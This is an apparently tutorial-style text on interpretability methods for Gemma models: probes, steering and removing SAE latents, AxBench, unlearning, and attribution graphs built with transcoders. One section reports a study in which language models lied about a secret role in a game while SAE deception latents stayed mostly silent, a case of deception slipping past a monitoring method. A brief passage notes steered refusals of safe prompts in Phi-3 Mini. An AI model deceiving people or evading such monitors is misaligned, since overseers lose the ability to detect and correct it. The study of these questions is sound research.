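A linear probe is built to separate two sets of prompts, and it may do so in a way that has nothing to do with how the model works. These results therefore don't show that probes find the model's real concepts where SAEs fail. Yoo and Skapars cite two older criticisms of probes. Hewitt and Liang argued in 2019 that a probe may learn the task itself or exploit surface clues, and Ravichander and others later questioned whether probes reveal what a model encodes or only what someone can recover from it.

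A small example shows how a perfect probe can be irrelevant to behaviour. Let y be 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, and suppose the activation is

x = yp + yq + noise

where p and q are directions at right angles. Imagine that p reflects the vocabulary of the prompt and q a judgement about what the user wants, and that the later layers which produce refusals respond only to q. A probe along p can classify every prompt correctly. But if someone changes the activation along p, the model's refusals stay the same. Test accuracy can't distinguish this probe from one along q, however many prompts the student adds, as long as the two go together. Prompts on which they come apart would help, and this is one reason to test on a different kind of example.

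The random-model baseline also takes much less compute for probes than for SAEs, since it only requires training a new probe on the random model's activations. If that probe scores almost as well as the original, the model's training added little to what the probe detects. A large gap would show only that training made the information easier to recover, and it would take a causal experiment to test whether the model relies on that information.

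### When no "deception latent" turns up

A model may have a concept of deception, or be deceiving someone, even when a search for deception latents fails. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had language models play a game in which lying about a secret role helps them win. All 38 models they tested lied at least once. Most Gemma Scope latents with labels like "deception and betrayal" did not activate on such transcripts, and only one, for secrecy, was reliably active. The study is preliminary, with small samples.

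Someone watching those latents would have missed the lies. But their inactivity doesn't show that Gemma lacked any representation of what it was doing. The labels came from automatic descriptions of text, and a latent that fires on stories about betrayal won't necessarily fire when the model itself makes a false statement. The relevant latent could have a different label or none. The SAE may also have split the concept among many latents or left it in the reconstruction error, and the concept could be clearer at another layer or token.

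In the harmful-intent experiment, no single latent matched the concept well, but a linear probe recovered it almost perfectly. An SAE search alone would have suggested that the information was missing. A linear probe is therefore a useful way to check whether information is missing, though a failed probe doesn't prove that it is. For example, Yoo and Skapars' role-play probe performed near chance on sandbagging, while a probe with better training data reached 0.87.

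How much a failed search shows depends on how often the same search succeeds when there is something to find. The student can estimate this by running it on concepts that linear probes show to be easily recoverable from the model, preferably ones as abstract as deception. Suppose they start out thinking it equally likely that the SAE has a usable deception latent and that it doesn't. If the search misses 60% of the test concepts, then after a failed search the chance that such a latent exists is still

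0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.38

If it misses only 10%, the chance falls to about 0.09. Even then, the conclusion is only about one dictionary at one layer.

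## Testing causes by steering and removing latents

The student's drug-dose latent may fire on every question about doses and still have no effect on the warnings in Gemma's answers. To find out, the student has to change the latent while Gemma is answering and see whether the warnings change.

### Two edits to an activation

Steering adds a multiple of the latent's direction to the activation:

x′ = x + αdⱼ

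The student picks the strength α, and the latent need not have been active. Removal subtracts exactly what the latent contributed on that token:

x′ = x − zⱼdⱼ

To see why this is the right amount, write the activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus its leftover error e:

x = c + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ + e

Setting zⱼ to zero removes only that latent's term and leaves the reconstruction error e unchanged. If the student passes on the edited reconstruction without e, the model loses both the latent and e, and losing e may do more damage. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by adding e back in some experiments and comparing the edited reconstruction with the unedited one in others.

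Many studies clamp a latent, which means setting it to a chosen value a:

x′ = x + (a − zⱼ)dⱼ

With a = 0, this is removal.

Removing latent j does not fully remove its direction dⱼ from the activation x, because the dictionary's directions overlap. Suppose latent j fires at 5 and another latent fires at 10, and their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3. Together they contribute 5 + 3 = 8 along dⱼ, so removing latent j leaves 3. Subtracting (x·dⱼ)dⱼ would remove the whole component, including the parts from other latents and the reconstruction error, so it tests the effect of the direction regardless of its source.

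### Whether the model normally uses the latent

If steering changes the output, the later layers respond to that direction. It doesn't follow that they rely on the latent in normal use.

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from small Gemma models. In the first-generation Gemma 2B, they took a latent that fired on text about evolution and tested how changing its value affected the model's answer to one multiple-choice question. When they set the latent to zero, the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99. Setting it to −5 changed little. Between −10 and −15 the right answer became less likely, and at about −20 the model was just as confident in a wrong one.

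A latent's strength can't go below zero, so steering at −20 produces an activation that this latent never causes by itself. The direction could change the answer, but the model didn't need the latent to answer correctly. Someone who had tried only −20 could easily have concluded that the model needed it.

To show that the model uses a latent, the student should keep to strengths that the latent reaches on real text. The simplest test is to remove the latent on prompts where it fires. The student could also give the latent the strength it had on a different prompt, as in the causal-editing test on which some frozen baselines matched trained SAEs. For example, suppose Gemma adds a warning when it answers a question about paracetamol but not when it answers one about salt. If setting the latent to its paracetamol strength makes the warning appear in the salt answer, and removing the latent makes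 the warning disappear from the paracetamol answer, the latent probably accounts for part of the difference.

Hoang and colleagues obtained a convincing result of this kind with Gemma 2 2B, though they used SAEs from SAEBench rather than Gemma Scope. In one of their tasks, the prompt assigns a label to each set of trigger words, and the model has to spot a set among distractors and give its label. They found latents active on at least 90% of the examples and removed them together at the last token, keeping e. On questions the model had answered correctly, removing nine latents of a TopK SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine others with similar firing rates and strengths left it at 93.6% on average over 20 random draws. Across four tasks and three types of SAE, removing the chosen latents always reduced accuracy more than removing the matched ones, although in one case the gap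 was small, with accuracies of 95.7% and 98.3% respectively. This is good evidence that the model uses each set of latents, but it doesn't show that every latent in a set matters.

### Names the model knows and names it doesn't

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used Gemma Scope to study why a model invents facts about some names and declines to answer about others. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B for facts about them. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped the rest. At the last token of each name, they gave every latent a score:

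s = (share of unknown names on which it fires) − (share of known names on which it fires)

After excluding latents that fire on more than 2% of random tokens, they chose the latent with the highest minimum score across the four types of name. Reversing the subtraction gave them a second latent, for known names. Both kinds of latent worked best in the middle layers. The latent for unknown names fires on a made-up player called Wilson Brown, the film "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

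The SAEs came from the base model, but Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat model because chat training teaches Gemma to decline. They added a latent's direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's turn. On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the unknown-name latent made the 2B model decline almost every time, for all four types of name. Adding the known-name latent made it decline slightly less often than usual. They then altered the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. The 9B model and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern more weakly.

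To learn how the effect comes about, the study also examined some attention heads in later layers that fetch facts from the name and carry them to the end of the prompt. These heads attend more to known names. Steering with the unknown-name latent reduced their attention even to a known name, and steering with the known-name latent increased it.

The experiments are strong evidence that the unknown-name direction can make Gemma 2 2B decline to answer. Blocking the direction reduced refusals, which is some evidence that the model uses it. The attention results add to this evidence by suggesting how the direction could affect the answer.

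The evidence that the model uses the latent has some gaps. Blocking a direction throughout the model removes far more than one latent's contribution. Ferrando and colleagues also counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so general damage from the edit could also have lowered the count. Their main results don't include a measure of fluency or general ability that would rule this out. They also don't include a difference-in-means vector (the average activation on unknown names minus the average on known ones), so the experiments don't show that an SAE was necessary to find such a direction.

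Ferrando and colleagues also used very high steering strengths, with an α of 400 to 550, about twice the length of the activation itself. If the steering vector is at right angles to the activation, their sum is √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24 times as long as the original activation. Gemma rescales this sum before each layer processes it, so the original content reaches the next layer at about 1/2.24, or 45%, of its usual strength. The paper gives answers at several strengths about the birthplace of a player called Leo Barnhorst. Without steering, the answer is Berlin. At 200 it is a refusal, at 500 it describes him as a professional soccer player (the players in the dataset are basketball players), and from 700 the answers start with stray characters.

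As a control for strength, they steered with ten random latents at the same layer and α. Ten is useful for judging a large effect, but it is a small number for a formal test. By the counting rule used earlier for shuffled labels, a latent with a larger effect than all ten has a p-value of 1/11 ≈ 0.09. With 20 random latents, the p-value would be 1/21 ≈ 0.048.

The latent labeled "unknown" may respond to how familiar a name looks rather than to whether Gemma can recall anything about it, because the names for which Gemma can recall several facts are mostly famous. Ferrando and colleagues also warn that their result doesn't imply other kinds of self-knowledge.

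### AxBench

A latent that can change a model's behaviour may still be a poor tool for doing so. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods of steering and detection, and its results were among the outside findings that had discouraged Smith and colleagues.

Wu and colleagues tested the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. They took the concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents, so every concept came with a latent. A language model wrote training examples for the methods that need them, 144 per concept. For steering, each method had to work the concept into answers to ordinary instructions. A GPT-4o judge scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

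score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. An answer with any rating of 0 scores 0, so a method can't score well by repeating the concept in gibberish. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
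|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

LoRA trains a small set of added weights, and ReFT-r1, the group's own method, learns one direction for both tasks. Prompting scored more than five times as high as the SAE on this steering scale. The difference-in-means vector also beat the SAE, but only modestly, winning about 59% of the comparisons on individual concepts.

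Choosing the latent with training examples made detection much better but didn't improve steering. The linear probe was nearly the best detector, yet it steered even worse than the SAE. A high AUROC is therefore not a good reason to pick a latent for steering.

Inaccurate labels may explain some of the SAEs' poor performance. Wu and colleagues note that Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions tend to focus on particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Steering with a mislabelled latent will fail to produce the labelled concept even if it reliably produces something else.

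### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that people had been steering with the wrong latents. They start from the 20 output tokens that a latent's direction promotes most when multiplied directly into the vocabulary. A latent has a high input score if the tokens that activate it most strongly are on this list. For the output score, they steer hard on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and take the token from the list that now ranks highest. If it has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, then

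P = (1 − r/V) × p

and the output score is P with steering minus P without it. This takes a single extra pass through the model per latent.

Latents rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. Latents in early layers tended to have high input scores, and latents in the last third of the model tended to have high output scores. A latent at layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Steering hard with it produced "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent at layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess, which matches its list of hair-related tokens.

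Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B, with and without a minimum output score:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, repeated with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

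Selecting latents by their output clearly helps, but by less than the two- to threefold improvement they report, which brings SAEs close to LoRA. The scores had already risen before they selected anything, perhaps because they drew different instructions or because the judge was inconsistent. Selection accounts for 0.253 of the total gain of 0.355 at layer 20, but only 0.083 of 0.330 at layer 31. The selected averages also cover only the latents that passed, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover every concept, so the higher average doesn't help a user who wants a concept whose latent failed.

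*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) also got close to LoRA, with a different method. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled Gemma Scope latents by matching their firing to the tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They then clamped the latents with e kept in place, tuning the strength for each one separately. Dropping the output score from their procedure made little difference, so better labels may explain as much of the gap as better selection does. However, they didn't use the AxBench concepts, and prompting also did better on theirs than on AxBench's, probably because the labels were simpler. Prompting still did better than the SAEs. They describe steering as controlled damage to the model and think it is more useful for checking a label than in a product.

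*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing only the latents with the best activation statistics gave suboptimal steering across several methods and tasks. Latents whose directions resembled a linear probe's tended to steer about equally well, as one would expect if the SAE had split a concept among them.

Even a well-chosen latent may not have the same effect on every prompt. Hoang and colleagues removed latents one at a time in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Of 10,632 latents connected with identifying a city's country, only 25 changed the scores in one consistent direction. Of 239 latents connected with copying words or applying rules from the prompt, 3 did. Their criteria were strict, and many of the other latents showed no pattern they could classify. But the result makes sense for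 copying, since a latent that helps copy "apple" in one prompt has to favour a different word in the next.

### What else changes

Farrell and colleagues tested unlearning with a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. They picked latents that fired often on hazardous material and rarely on Wikipedia text, and set them to a large negative value wherever they fired. They measured forgetting only on questions that the model had answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the options. They compared this method with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which uses fine-tuning.

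The SAE method could make the model fail as many of these questions as RMU did. It raised the loss on ordinary web text less than RMU did, but it did more harm to answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography. Farrell and colleagues conclude that SAEs or the ways of intervening with them would have to improve before the approach could compete with RMU. The method also leaves the knowledge in the weights and suppresses it only while the edit is running.

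Their control with random directions is especially useful. They intervened when the original latents were active, but pushed along the directions of random latents. This worked much worse in Gemma 2 2B, so the specific directions mattered. In the older Gemma 2B, it worked just as well as using the original directions. The edit may have been disrupting that model whenever biology came up, and without this control, researchers would have attributed the effect to the latents' meaning.

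Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, tested whether wider dictionaries make unlearning more precise. They trained models on invented authors, suppressed the latents most specific to one author, and divided the rise in loss on that author by the rise on the others. Going from about 4,000 latents to 64,000 raised this ratio from 1.08 to 5.52 in GPT-2 Large and from 3.08 to 6.06 in Llama 3.2 1B, but lowered it from 2.34 to 2.03 in GPT-2 Small. They compared the edited reconstruction with the untouched model, so both loss increases include the effect of losing the reconstruction error e. Some of the trend could therefore come from wider SAEs reconstructing the activations differently, which a comparison with the unedited reconstruction would settle.

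Side effects were also serious when researchers amplified a latent linked to refusing harmful requests. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports an experiment on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. The steered model refused more unsafe prompts, but its refusals of safe prompts rose disproportionately. It also did worse on tests of factual knowledge and reasoning. The researchers found no refusals in those tests, so excessive refusal doesn't explain the lower scores, and counting refusals alone would not have revealed the decline. On a broad multiple-choice exam, the model was less accurate in every subject and chose option C far too often.

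### Controls for a causal claim

A student who says that a latent changes Gemma's behaviour needs to rule out that any intervention of the same size would have had the same effect, and that the model has simply stopped working properly. The following controls largely address both concerns.

- **A random direction of equal size.** With a typical cosine similarity of 0.02 to the direction that a later layer reads, a random direction at α = 500 still moves that reading by about 10, before any rescaling. Other latents from the same SAE make a harder test than random vectors, because training has fitted them to directions in which Gemma's activations vary. For removal, the other latents should fire about as often and as strongly as the chosen one.
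- **A difference-in-means vector**, made from the same prompts and scaled to the same length. If it works as well, the student can still claim that the latent has an effect, but not that the SAE was needed to get it.
- **A range of strengths.** The student should report the whole curve, from zero to the point where the text breaks down, and mark the highest strength that the latent reaches on real text.
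- **Fluency and general ability.** Arad and colleagues used Gemma 2 9B to measure how predictable the steered text was, which catches gibberish. An unrelated exam catches damage that leaves the text fluent.
- **Fresh prompts**, which the student hasn't used to choose the latent or the strength. Some should be prompts on which the behaviour ought to stay the same, such as questions about famous players in Ferrando and colleagues' case.

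Suppose Gemma adds a warning to 160 of 200 new dose questions. After the student removes the latent, 46 of these answers lose the warning and 6 others gain one, a net loss of 40. If removal made no difference, losses and gains would be equally likely, and the net change would have a standard deviation of about √(46 + 6) ≈ 7.2. The student then removes 20 matched latents one at a time, and the largest net loss is 9. If scores on an unrelated exam stay the same, these results are good evidence that Gemma uses the original latent when it adds warnings. But 120 answers still contain a warning after that latent is removed, so most of the warnings don't depend on it.

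If removing the latent had changed nothing, the student still couldn't have concluded that drug doses don't affect whether Gemma gives a warning. Another latent might carry the same information, as the one for "short" did for the first letter, or the information might be in e. Removing the most closely related latents together would test the first possibility, and subtracting the whole component along dⱼ would also remove any part of e that lies in that direction.

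## Tracing circuits with transcoders

If removing the drug-dose latent makes Gemma's warnings disappear, the student knows the model uses the latent, but not how. There may be several steps between "500 mg" in the question and a sentence about seeing a doctor in the answer. An attribution graph maps these steps for a single prompt. Its nodes are active latents, and its edges show how they influence one another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic set out the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), and open tools now apply it to Gemma.

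### From SAEs to transcoders

Earlier circuit work used SAEs. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues estimated how much each SAE latent contributed to an output m, such as the model's preference for "are" over "is":

effect ≈ (z′ⱼ − zⱼ) × ∂m/∂zⱼ

Here z′ⱼ is the latent's strength on a contrasting prompt, and the second factor is the rate at which m changes with the latent. This is a linear approximation to everything the model does after latent j, including its MLP layers, which are nonlinear. Two SAE latents on either side of an MLP therefore have no fixed weight between them. McDougall and colleagues list extending this method to larger models as an open problem.

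A transcoder avoids the difficulty by taking the MLP's place. It reads the MLP's input x and imitates its output y with a few active latents:

ŷ = c + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

The formula is an SAE's with a different target, and its only non-linear step is the one that decides which latents are on. A skip transcoder adds a linear map S from input to output, which handles whatever part of the MLP's work is linear and leaves the latents to do the rest:

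ŷ = c + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ + Sx

Both of these are per-layer transcoders, because each imitates one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads from one layer but writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, with a separate direction for each. The imitation of layer ℓ adds up contributions from every layer k up to ℓ:

ŷ(ℓ) = Σₖ Σⱼ zⱼ(k) dⱼ(k→ℓ), for k ≤ ℓ

If a model carries one concept through ten layers, per-layer transcoders may show a chain of ten similar latents, while a cross-layer transcoder can show a single latent. The cross-layer transcoder is larger, though, since it needs 171 sets of directions for an 18-layer model instead of 18.

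This is what exists for Gemma, according to McDougall and colleagues and the documentation of *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open tool for building the graphs:

| Model | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | From the first Gemma Scope, without skip | 426,000 or 2.5 million latents, from outside DeepMind |
| Gemma 3 270M and 1B | Every layer, with or without skip | About 262,000 or 524,000 latents, with or without skip |
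| Gemma 3 4B, 12B and 27B | Every layer, with or without skip | None |

The tool's demonstration for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B uses transcoders trained on the base model, so errors there are likely to be larger. Gemma 3 has transcoders trained on its chat models, but it requires a part of the tool that is slower and still experimental, so Gemma 2 2B is easier to start with.

### Building the graph

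The procedure starts with an ordinary run of the model, which records all its activations on the prompt. Transcoders then replace the MLPs. Without further correction they are a rather poor substitute. Ameisen and colleagues' largest cross-layer transcoder, for an 18-layer research model, gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. (They used only prompts that the model got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases didn't inflate the figure.)

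To explain what the original model did, the method adds back what each transcoder missed. At every layer and token, the error e = y − ŷ becomes a node with a fixed value, so the corrected model exactly reproduces the original output. This match is not evidence that the latents are right, because the error nodes would produce the same match even if the transcoder had random weights.

Attention and normalisation still respond to the activations in non-linear ways. An attention pattern determines how much each token takes from each earlier token, and normalisation divides the residual stream by its overall size before a layer reads it. The method holds both at the values they had on this prompt. A latent's output then reaches later latents by linear routes only, and the edge from source s to target t is

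A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the source's strength and w is the weight of all the linear routes between them. For two latents on the same token in neighbouring layers, w is the dot product of the source's direction with the weights that the target's encoder applies, after the fixed rescaling. Between different tokens, the routes go through attention. Apart from a constant, the edges into a latent add up to the score that JumpReLU compares with its threshold.

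A short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges. Pruning ranks the nodes by their influence on the output, including influence through other nodes, and drops the weakest. With Ameisen and colleagues' settings, this typically removes nine tenths of the nodes, and the graph then explains 20% less of the behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain. By default, *circuit-tracer* keeps enough nodes to account for 80% of the total influence, then enough edges to account for 98%. A report should state these thresholds, since a node missing from the pruned graph may just have fallen below the cutoff.

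### From Dallas to Austin

A model can complete the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by going from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Anthropic's companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), traced this example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The student can try it on Gemma 2 2B, either on Neuronpedia without installing anything or with *circuit-tracer* on a free online GPU.

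The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the errors and the likely next tokens. Each token has one error node in each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, so even a ten-token prompt has 260 error nodes before pruning. The student labels each remaining latent from its dashboard. Several latents may concern Texas, some firing on Texan cities and others on the state's name.

The student then groups latents that have the same role on this prompt. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three latents fire on "Digital", each for different spellings and contexts, but they form one group because only the initial D matters here. Latents in a group should generally promote one another and push later nodes in the same direction. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all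 their cases. They also found labels written by people more reliable than automatic ones.

A student who expects to find Texas could easily put every doubtful latent in the Texas group. Fixing the groups before any intervention and listing the latents left out helps. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* attempts to group latents automatically on Gemma 2 2B, but its evidence covers only short factual prompts.

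Suppose the graph comes down to two groups, one for Texas and one that promotes the names of capitals. With invented numbers, its edges are:

| From | To | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| The word "Dallas" | Texas group | 8 |
| Errors | Texas group | 2 |
| The word "capital" | Say-a-capital group | 4 |
| Errors | Say-a-capital group | 1 |
| Texas group | "Austin" | 5 |
| Say-a-capital group | "Austin" | 3 |
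| Errors | "Austin" | 2 |

The Texas group has a total strength of 10 and a weight of 0.5 to "Austin", so the edge between them is 10 × 0.5 = 5. The edges into "Austin" add up to 10, which is its logit (the score that the model converts into a probability). If the graph also had a strong edge directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", the model might be using a memorised link between the two cities as well as the two-step route. Ameisen and colleagues found this kind of shortcut in a real graph when they traced how the 18-layer model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The graph had a route through latents about basketball, but also direct edges from the Michael Jordan latents to the answer.

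To test the two-step route, the student swaps the state. Running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas gives a group of California latents. Suppose they have a total strength of 9 and a weight of 0.5 to "Sacramento". Back on the Dallas prompt, the student sets the Texas latents to zero and the California latents to their Oakland strengths. If "Sacramento" started with a logit of 3, the graphs predict

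"Austin": 10 − 5 = 5

"Sacramento": 3 + 4.5 = 7.5

Sacramento should be about e^2.5 ≈ 12 times as likely as Austin, and the say-a-capital group should hardly change. The real numbers will differ because the edited model can turn on latents that were off in both graphs, but the direction of each change is still a testable prediction. If the model still answers "Austin", enough information about Texas reaches the output through other latents or the errors. If it answers "California", the swap changed the state but also interfered with the step from a state to its capital.

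The student also needs the controls from the previous section, such as swapping in unrelated latents of similar strength. If the predictions hold, the student can claim that on this prompt, Gemma 2 2B reaches "Austin" at least partly through latents that represent Texas. To make a claim about cities and capitals in general, they would have to repeat the swap with many other cities, including some where the graph might differ, such as a city that is itself the capital.

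### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from errors. Both use the absolute values of the edge weights, scaled so that the edges into each node add up to 1. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the words of the prompt rather than at error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come directly from error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output.

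In the Dallas graph, half of the input to "Austin" comes from the Texas group, three tenths from the say-a-capital group and two tenths from errors. Each group gets 80% of its own input from the prompt. The scores are therefore

replacement = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.64

completeness = 0.8

Completeness is 0.8 because errors supply a fifth of the input at every step. Replacement is lower because the errors accumulate along a route, and over three such steps it would fall to 0.8³ ≈ 0.51. A graph can therefore be fairly complete at each node and still attribute about half of the answer to unexplained errors.

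In a review of circuit research on Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others report a replacement score of 0.723 for one set of GPT-2 skip transcoders. The researchers then fine-tuned the transcoders so that a model using them without error nodes would make predictions closer to the original model's. The gap between the two sets of predictions, measured by KL divergence, shrank from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell to 0.705. Matching the model's output more closely therefore doesn't guarantee a graph with less error.

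There is no fixed score at which a graph is good enough, because scores vary with the prompt and the transcoders. Pruning also lowers the score if the removed latents count as errors, as they do in the review's version. The score is most useful for comparing graphs of the same prompt. A fully random transcoder would provide a baseline, and its score might be well above zero, since some influence goes from the words to the output through attention without passing through any MLP.

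McDougall and colleagues agree with the review that cross-layer transcoders give better graphs than per-layer ones. The review adds that per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse, which is reassuring for anyone studying the larger Gemma 3 models. They disagree about skip connections, which Google DeepMind's release announcement calls "strictly beneficial". In McDougall and colleagues' test on Gemma 3 1B, transcoders with skip connections needed fewer latents to account for a given share of the influence. On GPT-2, the review found that skip connections improved reconstruction but not the replacement score.

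Some of this is because the measures differ. A skip connection passes on whatever is in its input, including errors from earlier layers. Reconstruction counts all of that, while the replacement score counts only the part that comes from latents and the prompt. McDougall and colleagues' comparison of graphs also used a single prompt, "The National Data Authority (N". The student can build the graph both ways, and if both are equally easy to read, the version with the higher replacement score is probably the better choice.

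### Do interventions match the graphs?

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing groups of latents and measuring the effect on later groups and on the output. The results matched the graphs qualitatively, with some deviations. In the basketball example, suppressing either the "sport" group or the Michael Jordan group strongly affected the answer but affected the other group much less, as one would expect if the two groups influence the answer by parallel routes.

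In their addition example, 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one route that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When they suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the last-digit route weakened, the size estimate stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98, as if the last digit came from 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the latents for the final 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but this explanation of how it would change failed in the second case.

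The design of these tests affects how much they show. Ameisen and colleagues usually reversed the sign of latents instead of setting them to zero, and this reversal takes the latents outside their natural range. They kept attention patterns fixed during the intervention, so the model couldn't depart from the graph through changes in attention. For each group, they also chose the range of layers in which the intervention lowered the output most. A student who does the same should choose layers for the control latents in the same way, and should repeat the intervention with attention free to change. If the effect then disappears, the graph is a poor account of Gemma, though it may still be correct for the model with attention fixed.

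Circuits have fewer random baselines than SAEs, and Korznikov and colleagues' frozen baselines did not cover transcoders. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. Their title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives. In the Dallas example, one alternative is that the California latents make "Sacramento" more likely in any sentence, even one that doesn't mention capitals. Making the same swap in "Dallas is a city in the state of" would test this, because the answer should become "California" if the circuit explanation is right.

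For one combination of width and L0, Gemma Scope 2 includes cross-layer transcoders trained from different random seeds. As a further check, a student working on the 270M or 1B model can trace the same prompt with each version. The individual latents may well differ, but if the Texas step appears in only one version, it is probably an artifact of that transcoder.

### What the graph leaves out

Fixing the attention patterns hides why the model attended to one word and not another. The Dallas graph can show that information about Texas moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why the model attended to "Dallas". Ameisen and colleagues encountered this problem in the "DAG" example, where the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. They suspect its main effect was on attention. Later work has extended attribution graphs to attention, but when Lindsey and colleagues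 wrote their review, nobody had reproduced that work on open models.

The graph also omits latents that are off. Suppose the student asks why Gemma adds no warning to its answer about salt. A warning latent may have been close to firing, but something suppressed it. The graph of the salt prompt would then be missing both that latent and the edges that kept it off. Comparing it with a graph for paracetamol would show which latents are absent from the salt graph, and the student could then test them.

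Error nodes have edges going out but none coming in. The graph can show that the errors at layer 12 promoted "Austin" but not what produced those errors, so researchers can't trace back past a step that the transcoders failed to learn. Lindsey and colleagues report that in many cases there were too many error nodes to follow the important circuits.

Another limitation is that each graph covers only one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues compare it to an execution trace, the record of a single run of a program. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not directly how it adds any two numbers. They give evidence that this can leave out something important. Kantamneni and others had found that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with a form of trigonometry, but attribution graphs of addition do not show this. The graphs contain latents that work like entries in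 a lookup table, each for certain combinations of inputs. The transcoder may reproduce the right output on each prompt while breaking up the helix that makes the general method visible.

The weights between latents might seem to offer a way round this, because some of them are the same on every prompt. But all latents write to the same residual stream, so two latents that never fire together can have a large weight between them that has no effect in practice. Ameisen and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the weight Vᵢⱼ from latent i to latent j by a measure of how often and how strongly they fire together:

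Vᵢⱼ × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

where E is an average over many prompts. For a latent that promotes the names of games, this removed many unrelated connections and left more sensible ones. However, some very small weights came out near the top of the corrected list, so the result depends heavily on which latents occur together and less on how the model connects them. It also handles inhibition badly. For now, repeating interventions over many prompts is a better way to support a general claim.

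### Are the model's own neurons enough?

This approach assumes that the original MLP is too hard to read, which several researchers disputed in the autumn of 2026. An MLP's output is already a sum in which each neuron contributes its activation times one fixed vector. A graph of neurons therefore needs no error nodes for the MLPs and requires no training. Ameisen and colleagues had already noted that their method would work with neurons, though they preferred transcoders.

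In early 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs, and used them to build a complete method for tracing circuits. This contradicts a main reason for using a dictionary, the belief that a circuit made of neurons would have far too many parts.

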